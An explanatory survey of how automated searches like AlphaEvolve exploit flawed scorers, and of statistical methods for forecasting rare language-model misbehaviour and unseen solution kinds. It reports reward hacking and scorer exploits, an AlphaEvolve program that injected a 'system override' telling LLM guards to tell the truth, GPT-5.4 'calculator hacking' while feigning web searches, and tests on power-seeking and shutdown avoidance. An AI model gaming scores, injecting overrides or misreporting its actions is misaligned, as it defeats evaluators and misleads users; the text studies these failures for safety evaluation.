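AlphaEvolve often found high-scoring answers that did not solve the problem. One case involved how few triangles a network can have. Let ρ be the share of possible links that are present, and t the share of possible triangles. Mathematicians know the smallest t for every ρ, and the team tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve. They asked it for 100 networks, plotted each as a point (ρ, t), joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

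The area soon fell below the minimum that the known curve allows. The curve bulges upward between certain corners, so a straight line between them runs underneath it. Two of these corners are at (1/2, 0) and (2/3, 2/9). Halfway between them, at ρ = 7/12, the line gives t = 0.111, but every large network with that many links has a t of at least about 0.119, so the line passes through values that no such network can have. AlphaEvolve had placed its points, which all came from real networks, so that the lines between them cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

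To close the loophole, the team gave credit only for bounds that the submitted networks proved. Removing links never creates triangles, so a network at (ρ, t) shows that the minimum is at most t for every smaller ρ. Adding links raises the triangle share by at most three times the increase in ρ, so the same network also gives an upper bound on the minimum for every larger ρ. At ρ = 7/12, the two corner networks now give an upper bound of only 0.222. To lower it, AlphaEvolve had to supply a network with ρ near 7/12. With this score, it converged on the correct curve.

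The team noticed the mistake because they already knew the right answer. Running the search for longer would not have helped, because the false answers outscored every true one, so selecting the top scorer would always have picked a false one. AlphaEvolve could exploit the score without being told its purpose, since the team had told it only to find 100 lists of numbers and had not named the problem.

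A second loophole comes from checking a continuous condition at separate points. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the scorer estimated areas under curves numerically. A scorer that samples a function at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on will estimate zero area under a function that is zero at those points and large in between. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. For similar problems, the team allowed only step functions with fixed step widths, so the generator could no longer propose the functions that the selector misjudges.

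The team made the selector stricter for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. A program describes the sofa's path as a list of positions, and a scorer that checked only those positions would miss a sofa that passes through a wall between two of them. For a three-dimensional version, the team made every step very small and counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, while the team estimated the better of two earlier designs at 1.77.

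The score also determined how far a solution generalised. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for one square in each row and column. An easy arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, and the best uses 2,112. The prompt asked for a method that works for grids of every size, but the team scored programs only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 2025. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for all the perfect-square sizes, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

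In one case, the language model planned the exploit. The team invented a puzzle in which a player may ask two yes-or-no questions of guards, some of whom lie, before choosing one of three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee $110, but they averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood them. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The model then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". Its final program told the guard that a system override had suspended the guard's role and that the guard must tell the truth, which earned the full $110.

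### Whether the results were already within reach

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two for each and often had no expertise in the field.

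Two examples support this verdict. On a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, but other researchers soon raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to those behind the 1.1447 bound. A four-dimensional construction that looked impressive turned out to be nearly identical to one in a published paper. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper but could not tell whether the model had learned from it in training.

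The verdict is hard to test, however, because people judge what was within reach after they have seen the answer, and it doesn't mean that the results were expected. In October 2025, a group of mathematicians asked Wagner to use AlphaEvolve on a question about ways of shuffling a deck of cards. They wanted pairs of arrangements with the largest possible d-invariant, a measure of complexity. After an overnight run, AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code. One of the mathematicians, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group studied the short version and found that the arrangements lying between the two in a pair formed an enormous hypercube, a cube in many dimensions. They had not been looking for hypercubes, and another member, Geordie Williamson, said the structure had been in plain sight for 50 years.

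This strategy was fully unanticipated, and the score contained no error. The search found a high-scoring program, but people recognised what was interesting about it. The scorer measured only the d-invariant, so AlphaEvolve would have ranked a program with no pattern just as highly if it had the same score.

AlphaEvolve also helped the team find a mistake in their reasoning. They had worked out what they believed was the full range of values for which an inequality about polynomials always holds, and asked AlphaEvolve for examples that ruled out all other values. It could not rule out a small extra region. The team then realised they had overlooked the condition that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. Part of their argument needed real roots of equal size, but an odd number of such roots cannot add up to zero, as with five roots that are each 1 or −1. They conjectured two sharper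 inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

### Later results

AlphaEvolve was useful outside pure mathematics from the start. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the system in May 2025, it reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% in FlashAttention, a heavily optimised piece of code that many language models depend on. A few months later, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) described in *AI as a research partner* how they used AlphaEvolve to find structures that strengthen theorems about how hard some optimisation problems are to solve even approximately.

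Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists better bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem, as well as quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. AlphaEvolve also raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution to an electricity grid problem from 14% to over 88%. It proposed a counterintuitive and efficient circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an updated version of *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

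Unlike the study of 67 problems, the review lists only successes, so it can't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. Tao told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

By late 2026, DeepMind was also running searches with teams of agents that prove their results. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) applied this method to algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. Several independent teams of Gemini 4 agents worked on each problem and shared partial results and dead ends (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*). The agents reduced the computing resources needed for one arithmetic routine by a factor of more than 290, and the proof checker Lean confirmed that the new circuits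 work. Together with the Navier–Stokes proof, these results suggest that the limits the team found in 2025 came partly from the models and scorers of the time.

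## Forecasting rare behaviours that can be named in advance

The AlphaEvolve team learned about loopholes by watching the search exploit them. Predicting an exploit is easiest when someone can already say what to look for. A programmer who has seen a sorting function store its test answers can write a detector for stored answers and run it on every new candidate. But a rare exploit may not appear in a small test. If 3 in 1,000 candidates store answers on average, a test of 1,000 candidates would still contain no cases about 5% of the time. After a test with no cases, a search that draws 100,000 candidates might therefore produce 300 cases or none.

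Researchers can use a small test to estimate how often a rare behaviour will occur, either by extrapolating from near misses or by sampling from an altered model in which the behaviour is common. They developed both methods mainly to estimate how often a language model will give harmful answers once it has millions of users.

### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's probability of producing a behaviour, called the elicitation probability, p, rather than just whether a single answer shows it. Two queries may both fail to produce the behaviour in a test, even though p is one in ten thousand for one and one in a trillion for the other. Because p distinguishes such queries, its highest values in a small test can help predict the highest value among many more queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting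 rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and working out how cold it is further down.

The method has five steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each the share S of all queries that would score higher. For the i-th highest, the estimate is i/(m + 1).
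4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard curves, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel. Under a Gumbel curve, the share of scores above ψ is

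S = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(ψ − μ)/β),

and μ and β set the curve's position and width. At high scores ε is tiny, so 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε, and log S is almost equal to −(ψ − μ)/β. This is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The choice of the Gumbel rests on an analogy with the way language models improve during training, not on a proof.

For the last step, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S = 1/n, and

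log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints the last line with −b instead of +b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct sign. Reversing the conversion in step 2 turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose a test has 1,000 queries and its ten highest scores lie on a straight line. The highest p is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. The line then passes through ψ = −2.22 at S = 1/1,000 and through ψ = −2.63 at S = 1/100, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so

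Q = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41,

and p is about 0.017. The test contained nothing worse than a one-in-10,000 query, but a deployment of 100,000 queries should contain one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. With the sign as printed, the forecast would have been 99.6%.

Each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by 1.5, so −log p follows a power law in n. The forecast for coverage also depended on the shape of a tail, in that case the tail of problems that a model almost never solves.

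If the model answers each of the 100,000 queries once, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is roughly 10%, because many queries with smaller probabilities add to the risk from the worst query.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models, with 19 specified harmful outputs and 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. This fell to 72% across all settings, which ranged from 100 to 1,000 test queries and from 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

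A simpler baseline fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a straight line to the highest ten. Its average error was about 250-fold, and it underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

Most of these figures concern the probability of one exact output, which researchers can calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling answers. But a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted the harmful ones. When no test query had a more than 50% chance of producing a harmful answer but a query in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

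They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving the model's weights elsewhere. The "queries" here were different sets of standing instructions. For questions where the unwanted answer was not the more likely one under any instructions in the test, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. This advantage is small, and a model's choices in such questions may not match its actions in a real task.

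The forecasts can also help choose a generator. With a fixed budget, a search for the query with the highest p can use a cheap model many times or an expensive one less often. Choosing by forecast identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. It was right 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

Real messages gave worse results. Schwarzer and Niekum took users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, the forecast was too low. They explain such errors with a formula that holds approximately for large tests:

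forecast − true highest score ≈ T + C − G.

T is noise from the random choice of test queries. It usually raises the forecast. The highest test score tends to be rarer than its assigned rank of 1/(m + 1) implies, so scores appear to climb faster than they do. C comes from any bend in the true tail and can have either sign. G appears when the deployment contains a dangerous kind of query that was too rare to turn up in the test. The line then describes only the other kinds, so the forecast is too low.

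The straight line may have done better in the original experiments because Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a given output from the same instructions, while real users make many different kinds of requests.

### Sampling from an altered model

Extrapolation requires a value of p for each test query, and measuring a p of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an altered version that gives harmful answers often, sample from that version, and correct for the alteration:

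estimate of p = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/A(x).

The sum runs over k sampled answers. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if a detector flags it as harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and A(x) is the altered model's probability of giving it.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model is 2,000 times as likely to give each of those answers. Out of 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts for 1/2,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Five hundred samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

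The method is much less reliable if the alteration favours some harmful answers over others. Suppose one type of answer accounts for half of the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer, but the altered model gives it only once in 100,000 attempts. This type will be missing from 199 of every 200 batches of 500 answers, and the estimate from those batches will be about half the true value. In the remaining batch, one such answer will count as five harmful answers and raise the estimate to about 100 times the true value. Averaging over many batches would give the right value, but a researcher usually has only one.

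Angell and colleagues chose their altered models to limit this problem. Across 313 queries and five open models, their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per query, and a one-in-10,000 event has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the method is accurate for more common events than for the rarest ones.

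The estimates also showed that ordinary rephrasing, with no attempt to trick the model, could change p by several orders of magnitude. In one case p rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words. Estimates for many queries were a better guide. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 rephrased queries to closely predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%. This was an easy test, because the random split put versions of the same original query in both groups and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

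Later work extends importance sampling to rarer events and to other kinds of access:

- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model with a signal that rises as an answer gets closer to the target behaviour, so they don't need examples of the behaviour to begin with. For some events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the cost of training. The events were harmless and the models small, which allowed the researchers to check the true probabilities.
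- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers. Models that all answered more than 99.9% of questions correctly still differed by up to 2.4 times in how often they failed.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a related method that needs only a model's answers, and tried it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To estimate how often answers become extremely long, they keep the random prompts with the longest answers, make variations that stay above that length, and repeat. If three rounds each keep 10% and a fifth of the final group reaches the target length, the probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.0002.

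Eshra and colleagues use a method that resembles an evolutionary loop and also needs a score that reflects partial progress. But it tracks how much probability each round discards, so it can estimate how often the original random prompts produce long answers. Eshra and colleagues warn that this is not the rate for real users, who write different prompts.

### What changes when a search adapts

These forecasts assume that someone has named the behaviour, that a detector recognises it, and that the model and the mix of queries stay the same. Best-of-N sampling with a fixed model can meet all these conditions. An evolutionary loop changes the mix of queries, because each round puts earlier high-scoring outputs into the next prompt, which shifts the queries towards whatever the selector rewards. Reinforcement learning changes the model as well.

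The resulting error can be large. Suppose a hack needs two changes to a program, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in an attempt. Independent attempts produce the hack once in a million tries, so a forecast based on them gives a 1% chance of seeing it in 10,000 attempts. If the first change improves the score by itself, an evolutionary loop keeps it and needs about 2,000 attempts on average to find both. The chance of a hack within 10,000 attempts is then above 99.9%.

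Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts as new data arrive, which would help with gradual changes. In this example, a forecast made after the loop keeps the first change would be accurate, but by then the hack is only 1,000 attempts away on average.

Adaptation can also defeat the detector. If the selector rejects every program the detector flags, the surviving programs will include any hacks the detector misses. A count of flagged programs would then fall even if hacking became more common.

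A researcher can avoid the problem of changing queries by treating each complete run of the search as one trial. Changes within a run then don't matter, as long as later runs have the same length, kinds of task and selector. However, a test needs hundreds of complete runs, and its results don't apply to longer runs.

### Tests on agents

Schwarzer and Niekum treated whole runs as trials and applied the straight-line forecast to them, which they believe is its first use outside language models. A small neural network had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and its score on each layout was the reward it lost compared with the best possible route. About 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. A test of 96 layouts contains none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 contains at least one about 94% of the time, so the forecast was usually too low, as the researchers intended.

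Training the agent to make its own worst results easier to forecast cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14. Ordinary training for higher reward did about as well, with a factor of 15. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the forecasting-focused training and 26 for ordinary training.

Training a model to be predictable can make it less safe. In another experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained it only to make the forecast accurate, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Part of the improvement in the forecast came from this loss of safety. Their main method prevents this by blocking the part of each training update that would raise a risk score.

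OpenAI has tested a more direct forecasting method on real products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

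The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that OpenAI already knew about. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Changes in what users asked explained little of the gap, which arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of the real product closely enough.

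Agents are harder to simulate this way because their actions depend on files, networks and other programs. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using another language model to imitate the tools' responses. Once this model had the original code, records of earlier tool responses and other aids, a judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in both. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic, but GPT-5.4 was already in use, so the comparison did not test a forecast for a new model.

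Direct counting still does not work for very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues propose including more risky conversations and correcting for their overrepresentation afterwards, as in importance sampling. They note that even this would not be enough if a new model's tools or abilities allow failures that the old conversations are unlikely to elicit.

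## Estimating how many kinds of solution remain unseen

A programmer can count how often a search has produced each familiar strategy and use those counts to estimate how many unfamiliar ones it has yet to produce. This works even though nobody can write a detector for a strategy that no one has thought of.

Biologists met the same problem with animals, and statisticians still call it the unseen species problem. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years there (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016, *Estimating the number of unseen species*). The counts of rarely caught species contain a lot of information about the species he had not yet caught.

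### The chance that the next sample is new

Suppose a search draws 10,000 candidates, someone sorts them into kinds of solution, and 50 kinds turn up exactly once. Take any one candidate out of the sample and ask whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. The answer is no for exactly 50 of the 10,000 candidates, so 0.5% of them would have been new if they had come last. If the candidates are independent draws from the same distribution, the next one has about the same chance of being new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

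discovery probability ≈ f₁/n = 50/10,000 = 0.005,

where n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of kinds seen once.

The algebra gives the same answer. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all kinds. The expected chance that the next sample is new is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. Each term in the second sum has one extra factor of 1 − pᵢ, so the estimate is too high on average, but by at most 1/n. Calculating the estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common they are.

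A single sample can still mislead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution: with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.051, ten times the estimate. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about a million samples. The typical error is much smaller, roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If f₂ is 20, the typical error is about 0.001.

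### How many new kinds a longer search will find

If the discovery probability stayed at 0.005, another 10,000 samples would bring 50 new kinds. We should expect fewer, because each kind is new only once and the probability falls as the search finds more of them. In 1956, Good and G. H. Toulmin worked out how to correct for this decline.

Let λ be the number of times a kind is expected to appear in the first sample, and let the second sample be t times as large as the first. The chance that the kind is missing from the first sample and present in the second is approximately

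e^(−λ) (1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ) (tλ − t²λ²/2! + t³λ³/3! − …).

The quantities e^(−λ)λ, e^(−λ)λ²/2! and e^(−λ)λ³/3! are the chances of seeing the kind exactly once, twice and three times in the first sample. Added up over all kinds, they become the expected numbers of kinds seen once, twice and three times, which the search has already counted. Therefore

new kinds ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

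Suppose the first 10,000 candidates include 50 kinds seen once, 20 seen twice, 9 seen three times and 4 seen four times. The remaining candidates belong to 17 very common kinds, each of which adds or subtracts one in the sum, and these terms mostly cancel. Doubling the sample means t = 1, so the search should find about 50 − 20 + 9 − 4 = 35 new kinds. The same calculation on Corbet's table, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, gives 75 new species.

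The formula becomes unreliable for longer searches. With t = 2, the same four counts give 100 − 80 + 72 − 64 = 28, fewer new kinds than in a search half as long. With t = 3, they give −111. The full series is still right on average, but it multiplies each count by a higher power of t than the last, so small chance differences in the counts cause huge errors in the forecast. For example, Corbet caught six species 15 times each, which at t = 2 would add 6 × 2¹⁵, or nearly 200,000, to the forecast.

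### How far any method can extrapolate

Statisticians have used a steadier version since the 1970s, but Orlitsky and colleagues were the first to prove how well it works. It cuts the series off after a random number of terms, L, and averages over the possible cut-offs:

new kinds ≈ Σ −(−t)^i × P(L ≥ i) × fᵢ.

The factor P(L ≥ i), the chance that the series reaches term i, shrinks the later terms. Errors from cutting the series off at a positive term and at a negative term tend to go in opposite directions, so averaging over cutoffs cancels much of the error.

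Orlitsky and colleagues divide the prediction error by the number of extra samples, tn, square the result, and average it under the worst possible distribution. For t of 1 or more, a well-chosen version of the estimator keeps this average below a constant times n^(−1/t). They also prove that for large t no method can do better than about n^(−c/t), where c is another constant. For a fixed accuracy, therefore, no method can reliably predict beyond a t proportional to log n. The result requires independent draws from one unchanging distribution, or one of three closely related sampling schemes, such as drawing without replacement. It holds however many kinds there are and however common each one is.

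Increasing the number of samples a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, raises log n from 9.2 to 13.8, so the furthest t increases by only half. The theorem's standard of accuracy is also loose for a search that rarely finds anything new. In the example above, an error equal to 1% of the next 10,000 samples would be 100 kinds, almost three times the forecast of 35.

Predicting further requires an assumption about the rare kinds. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, follows earlier statisticians in assuming that their probabilities follow a power law. If the search has seen S kinds so far, the forecast is

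new kinds ≈ S × ((1 + t)^a − 1), with a = f₁/S.

In the example, S is 100 and a is 0.5. The formula predicts 41 new kinds for a doubling of the sample, close to the 35 from Good–Toulmin, and 900 for a sample a hundred times as large. If only 150 kinds exist, the second forecast is far too high, and the first 10,000 candidates may not reveal the error.

### What software tests have missed

A fuzzer is a program that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Its users have to decide when to stop. A week without a crash is encouraging but doesn't show that no crash is possible. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a captured animal and each path through the tested software's code as a species.

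He ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the discovery probability was 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After a day, the probability had dropped to 0.8 in a million. The time since the last new path, which AFL normally displays, was a much worse guide and sometimes changed by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

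If no input has crashed the program so far, the discovery probability is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will crash it, because a crash would be a new kind of behaviour. But AFL tested about 61 million inputs in 12 hours, so even with a discovery probability of 0.8 in a million, it could find nearly 50 new paths in the next 12 hours.

Estimating the total number of paths is harder. Böhme used a standard formula from ecology, S + f₁²/(2f₂), which is meant as a lower limit. With his counts, the formula gives an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after a day, when the display reported that AFL had found 98% of them. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the second estimate was too low. The first was probably too high.

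Böhme then ran AFL ten times for 100 hours on each of six programs, a total of 8.2 months of computing. For four of them, the estimated total came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours, though that final value was also an estimate. For libxml2, a program that reads a common document format, the estimate never settled. It was about 8,900 paths after six hours, but AFL had found more than 10,800 on average after 800 hours.

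### Estimates that reach far beyond the sample

The Thomson problem in physics is to work out how N mutually repelling charged particles arrange themselves on a sphere. Many arrangements are stable, meaning the particles return to their places after a small push, even if another arrangement has lower energy. Calef, Griffiths and Schulz (2015), in *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem*, collected stable arrangements by starting from random positions and letting a computer move the particles until they settled. After months of computation on many processors, they were still finding new arrangements for most values of N between 120 and 180.

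Calef and colleagues used Good–Turing to estimate the combined probability of all the unseen arrangements. They then fitted a power law to the rarer observed arrangements and extended it until it accounted for the missing probability. For 180 particles, their fitted curves give about 3,600 arrangements seen and 28,000 in total. Because the total depends on the power law continuing, they claim only that there are substantially more arrangements than they observed.

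Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, extrapolated much further beyond their sample to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models can produce but have not yet. They asked each of several models 30,000 times to list 20 theorems, and kept the answers they could find on Wikipedia or in two mathematical databases. They then used the smoothed formula to predict how many more theorems would appear in a hundred times as many answers.

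| Model | Theorems stated | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 |

ChatGPT-3.5 stated more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower because a smaller share of its output was rare theorems. To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and predicted what the hidden part contained. The predictions were close but covered only t = 1, 2 and 3.

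The totals in the table use t = 100. With 600,000 answers, log n is about 13, so t = 100 is far outside the range in which Orlitsky and colleagues could promise accuracy. Their error bound, n^(−1/t), is then about 0.87, while guessing that half of all extra samples will be new never gives an error above 0.25. Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because their estimates levelled off at around t = 80, but this plateau is no evidence that a model is running out of theorems. The formula levels off whatever the data. As t grows, the weight on theorems seen once approaches k, the largest number of terms the formula can use, which the researchers set at 6, 8 or 10.

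Clearer instructions and more random sampling both raised the estimated totals, so the method measures the range of answers a model would eventually give to a particular prompt, which can be far smaller than the range it could produce with other prompts. GPT-5.1 named 19 battlefields in 5,000 ordinary answers. Good–Turing would have put the chance that the next answer named a new one at 0.4% at most, yet Luo and colleagues obtained 1,307 using random words.

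### What counts as one kind

All these estimates start from a list of kinds, so someone has to decide which solutions count as the same kind. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered 15 times when asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three answers appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer is new is 3/15, or 0.20.

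Grouping the same answers as "Gulf state" or "other" leaves only Russia appearing once, and the estimate falls to 0.07. Counting every different wording as a new kind may raise it to 1. The same problem arises with the sorting functions. Almost every program is unique as a text, so if each distinct text counts as a kind, the search almost always finds something new. If the only kinds are "passes" and "fails", it stops finding new kinds almost at once. A useful level of detail lies between these extremes, perhaps grouping functions by the method they use, but no formula determines it.

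Vipulanandan and colleagues address a different weakness of small samples. If Russia had not come up, the estimate would have been based on two answers instead of three. They move the estimate towards 0.5 when it depends heavily on kinds seen once. In 360 experiments on artificial data and word counts, this made the estimates steadier, mostly when samples were small and there were many rare kinds.

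Some fields have a natural rule for sorting solutions into kinds. Calef and colleagues counted two arrangements of particles as the same if a rotation or reflection made them match to within one five-thousandth of the smallest distance between particles. Even there, a faster test based on which particles were neighbours would have counted two different arrangements of 102 particles as one. Theorems were easy to count because they have names and web pages. Li and colleagues say that proof techniques would be much harder to count, because a complicated proof often combines several. Strategies for solving a programming task are more like proof techniques than theorems.

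### Searches that change as they learn

The formulas require independent samples from one distribution, which evolutionary loops and reinforcement learning don't provide. The fuzzer AFL doesn't either, because it keeps any input that reaches new code and modifies it further, so its results can show how the formulas perform in such cases. Ten minutes into the test of libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%. In another experiment, a run seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to 2,500 after some 65 hours. Most of his forecasts for later in a run were much better, often within one percentage point.

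*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that generate candidates, check them, store the ones that pass in an archive and retrain on the results. It points out that Good–Turing, applied to one round, estimates what is missing from that round. Suppose a loop writes 1,000 programs in its fiftieth round, each of a different kind, and it has found all of those kinds before. Each kind appears once in the round, so the estimate is 1,000/1,000, even though the loop has found nothing new. A better measure is the share of the round's candidates that are correct and of a kind not yet in the archive, which is zero in this example.

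This share still describes only the present generator, and retraining can make undiscovered solutions rarer. In the simplest version of their model, each round of training multiplies the advantage of solutions the system has accepted over those it has not found. Suppose a solution would appear 0.1 times on average in the next round, and training halves that figure every round. The expected number of appearances over all future rounds is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, or 0.2. The search therefore has at most a 20% chance of ever finding the solution.

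Tying each new generator to a fixed starting distribution prevents this, so discovery continues. But Avestimehr and colleagues show that if the probabilities of correct solutions follow a power law with exponent α above 1, finding D of them takes a number of samples proportional to D^α. With α = 2, finding ten times as many solutions takes a hundred times as many samples. These results are theorems about a simplified model of training, and the paper does not test them on a real system.

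### Whether the new kinds are good or bad

A forecast of 35 new kinds of solution would be the same whether they were all trivial variations, all exploits, or one breakthrough and 34 failures.

A search with an imperfect selector may also count mistakes as discoveries. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, and the selector accepts 0.1% of the wrong ones and all of the correct ones. When 5% of candidates are new correct solutions, only about 1% of additions to the archive are mistakes. When new correct solutions fall to 0.05% of candidates, half of the additions are mistakes. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap, because the selector has to become more accurate just as discoveries become harder to find.

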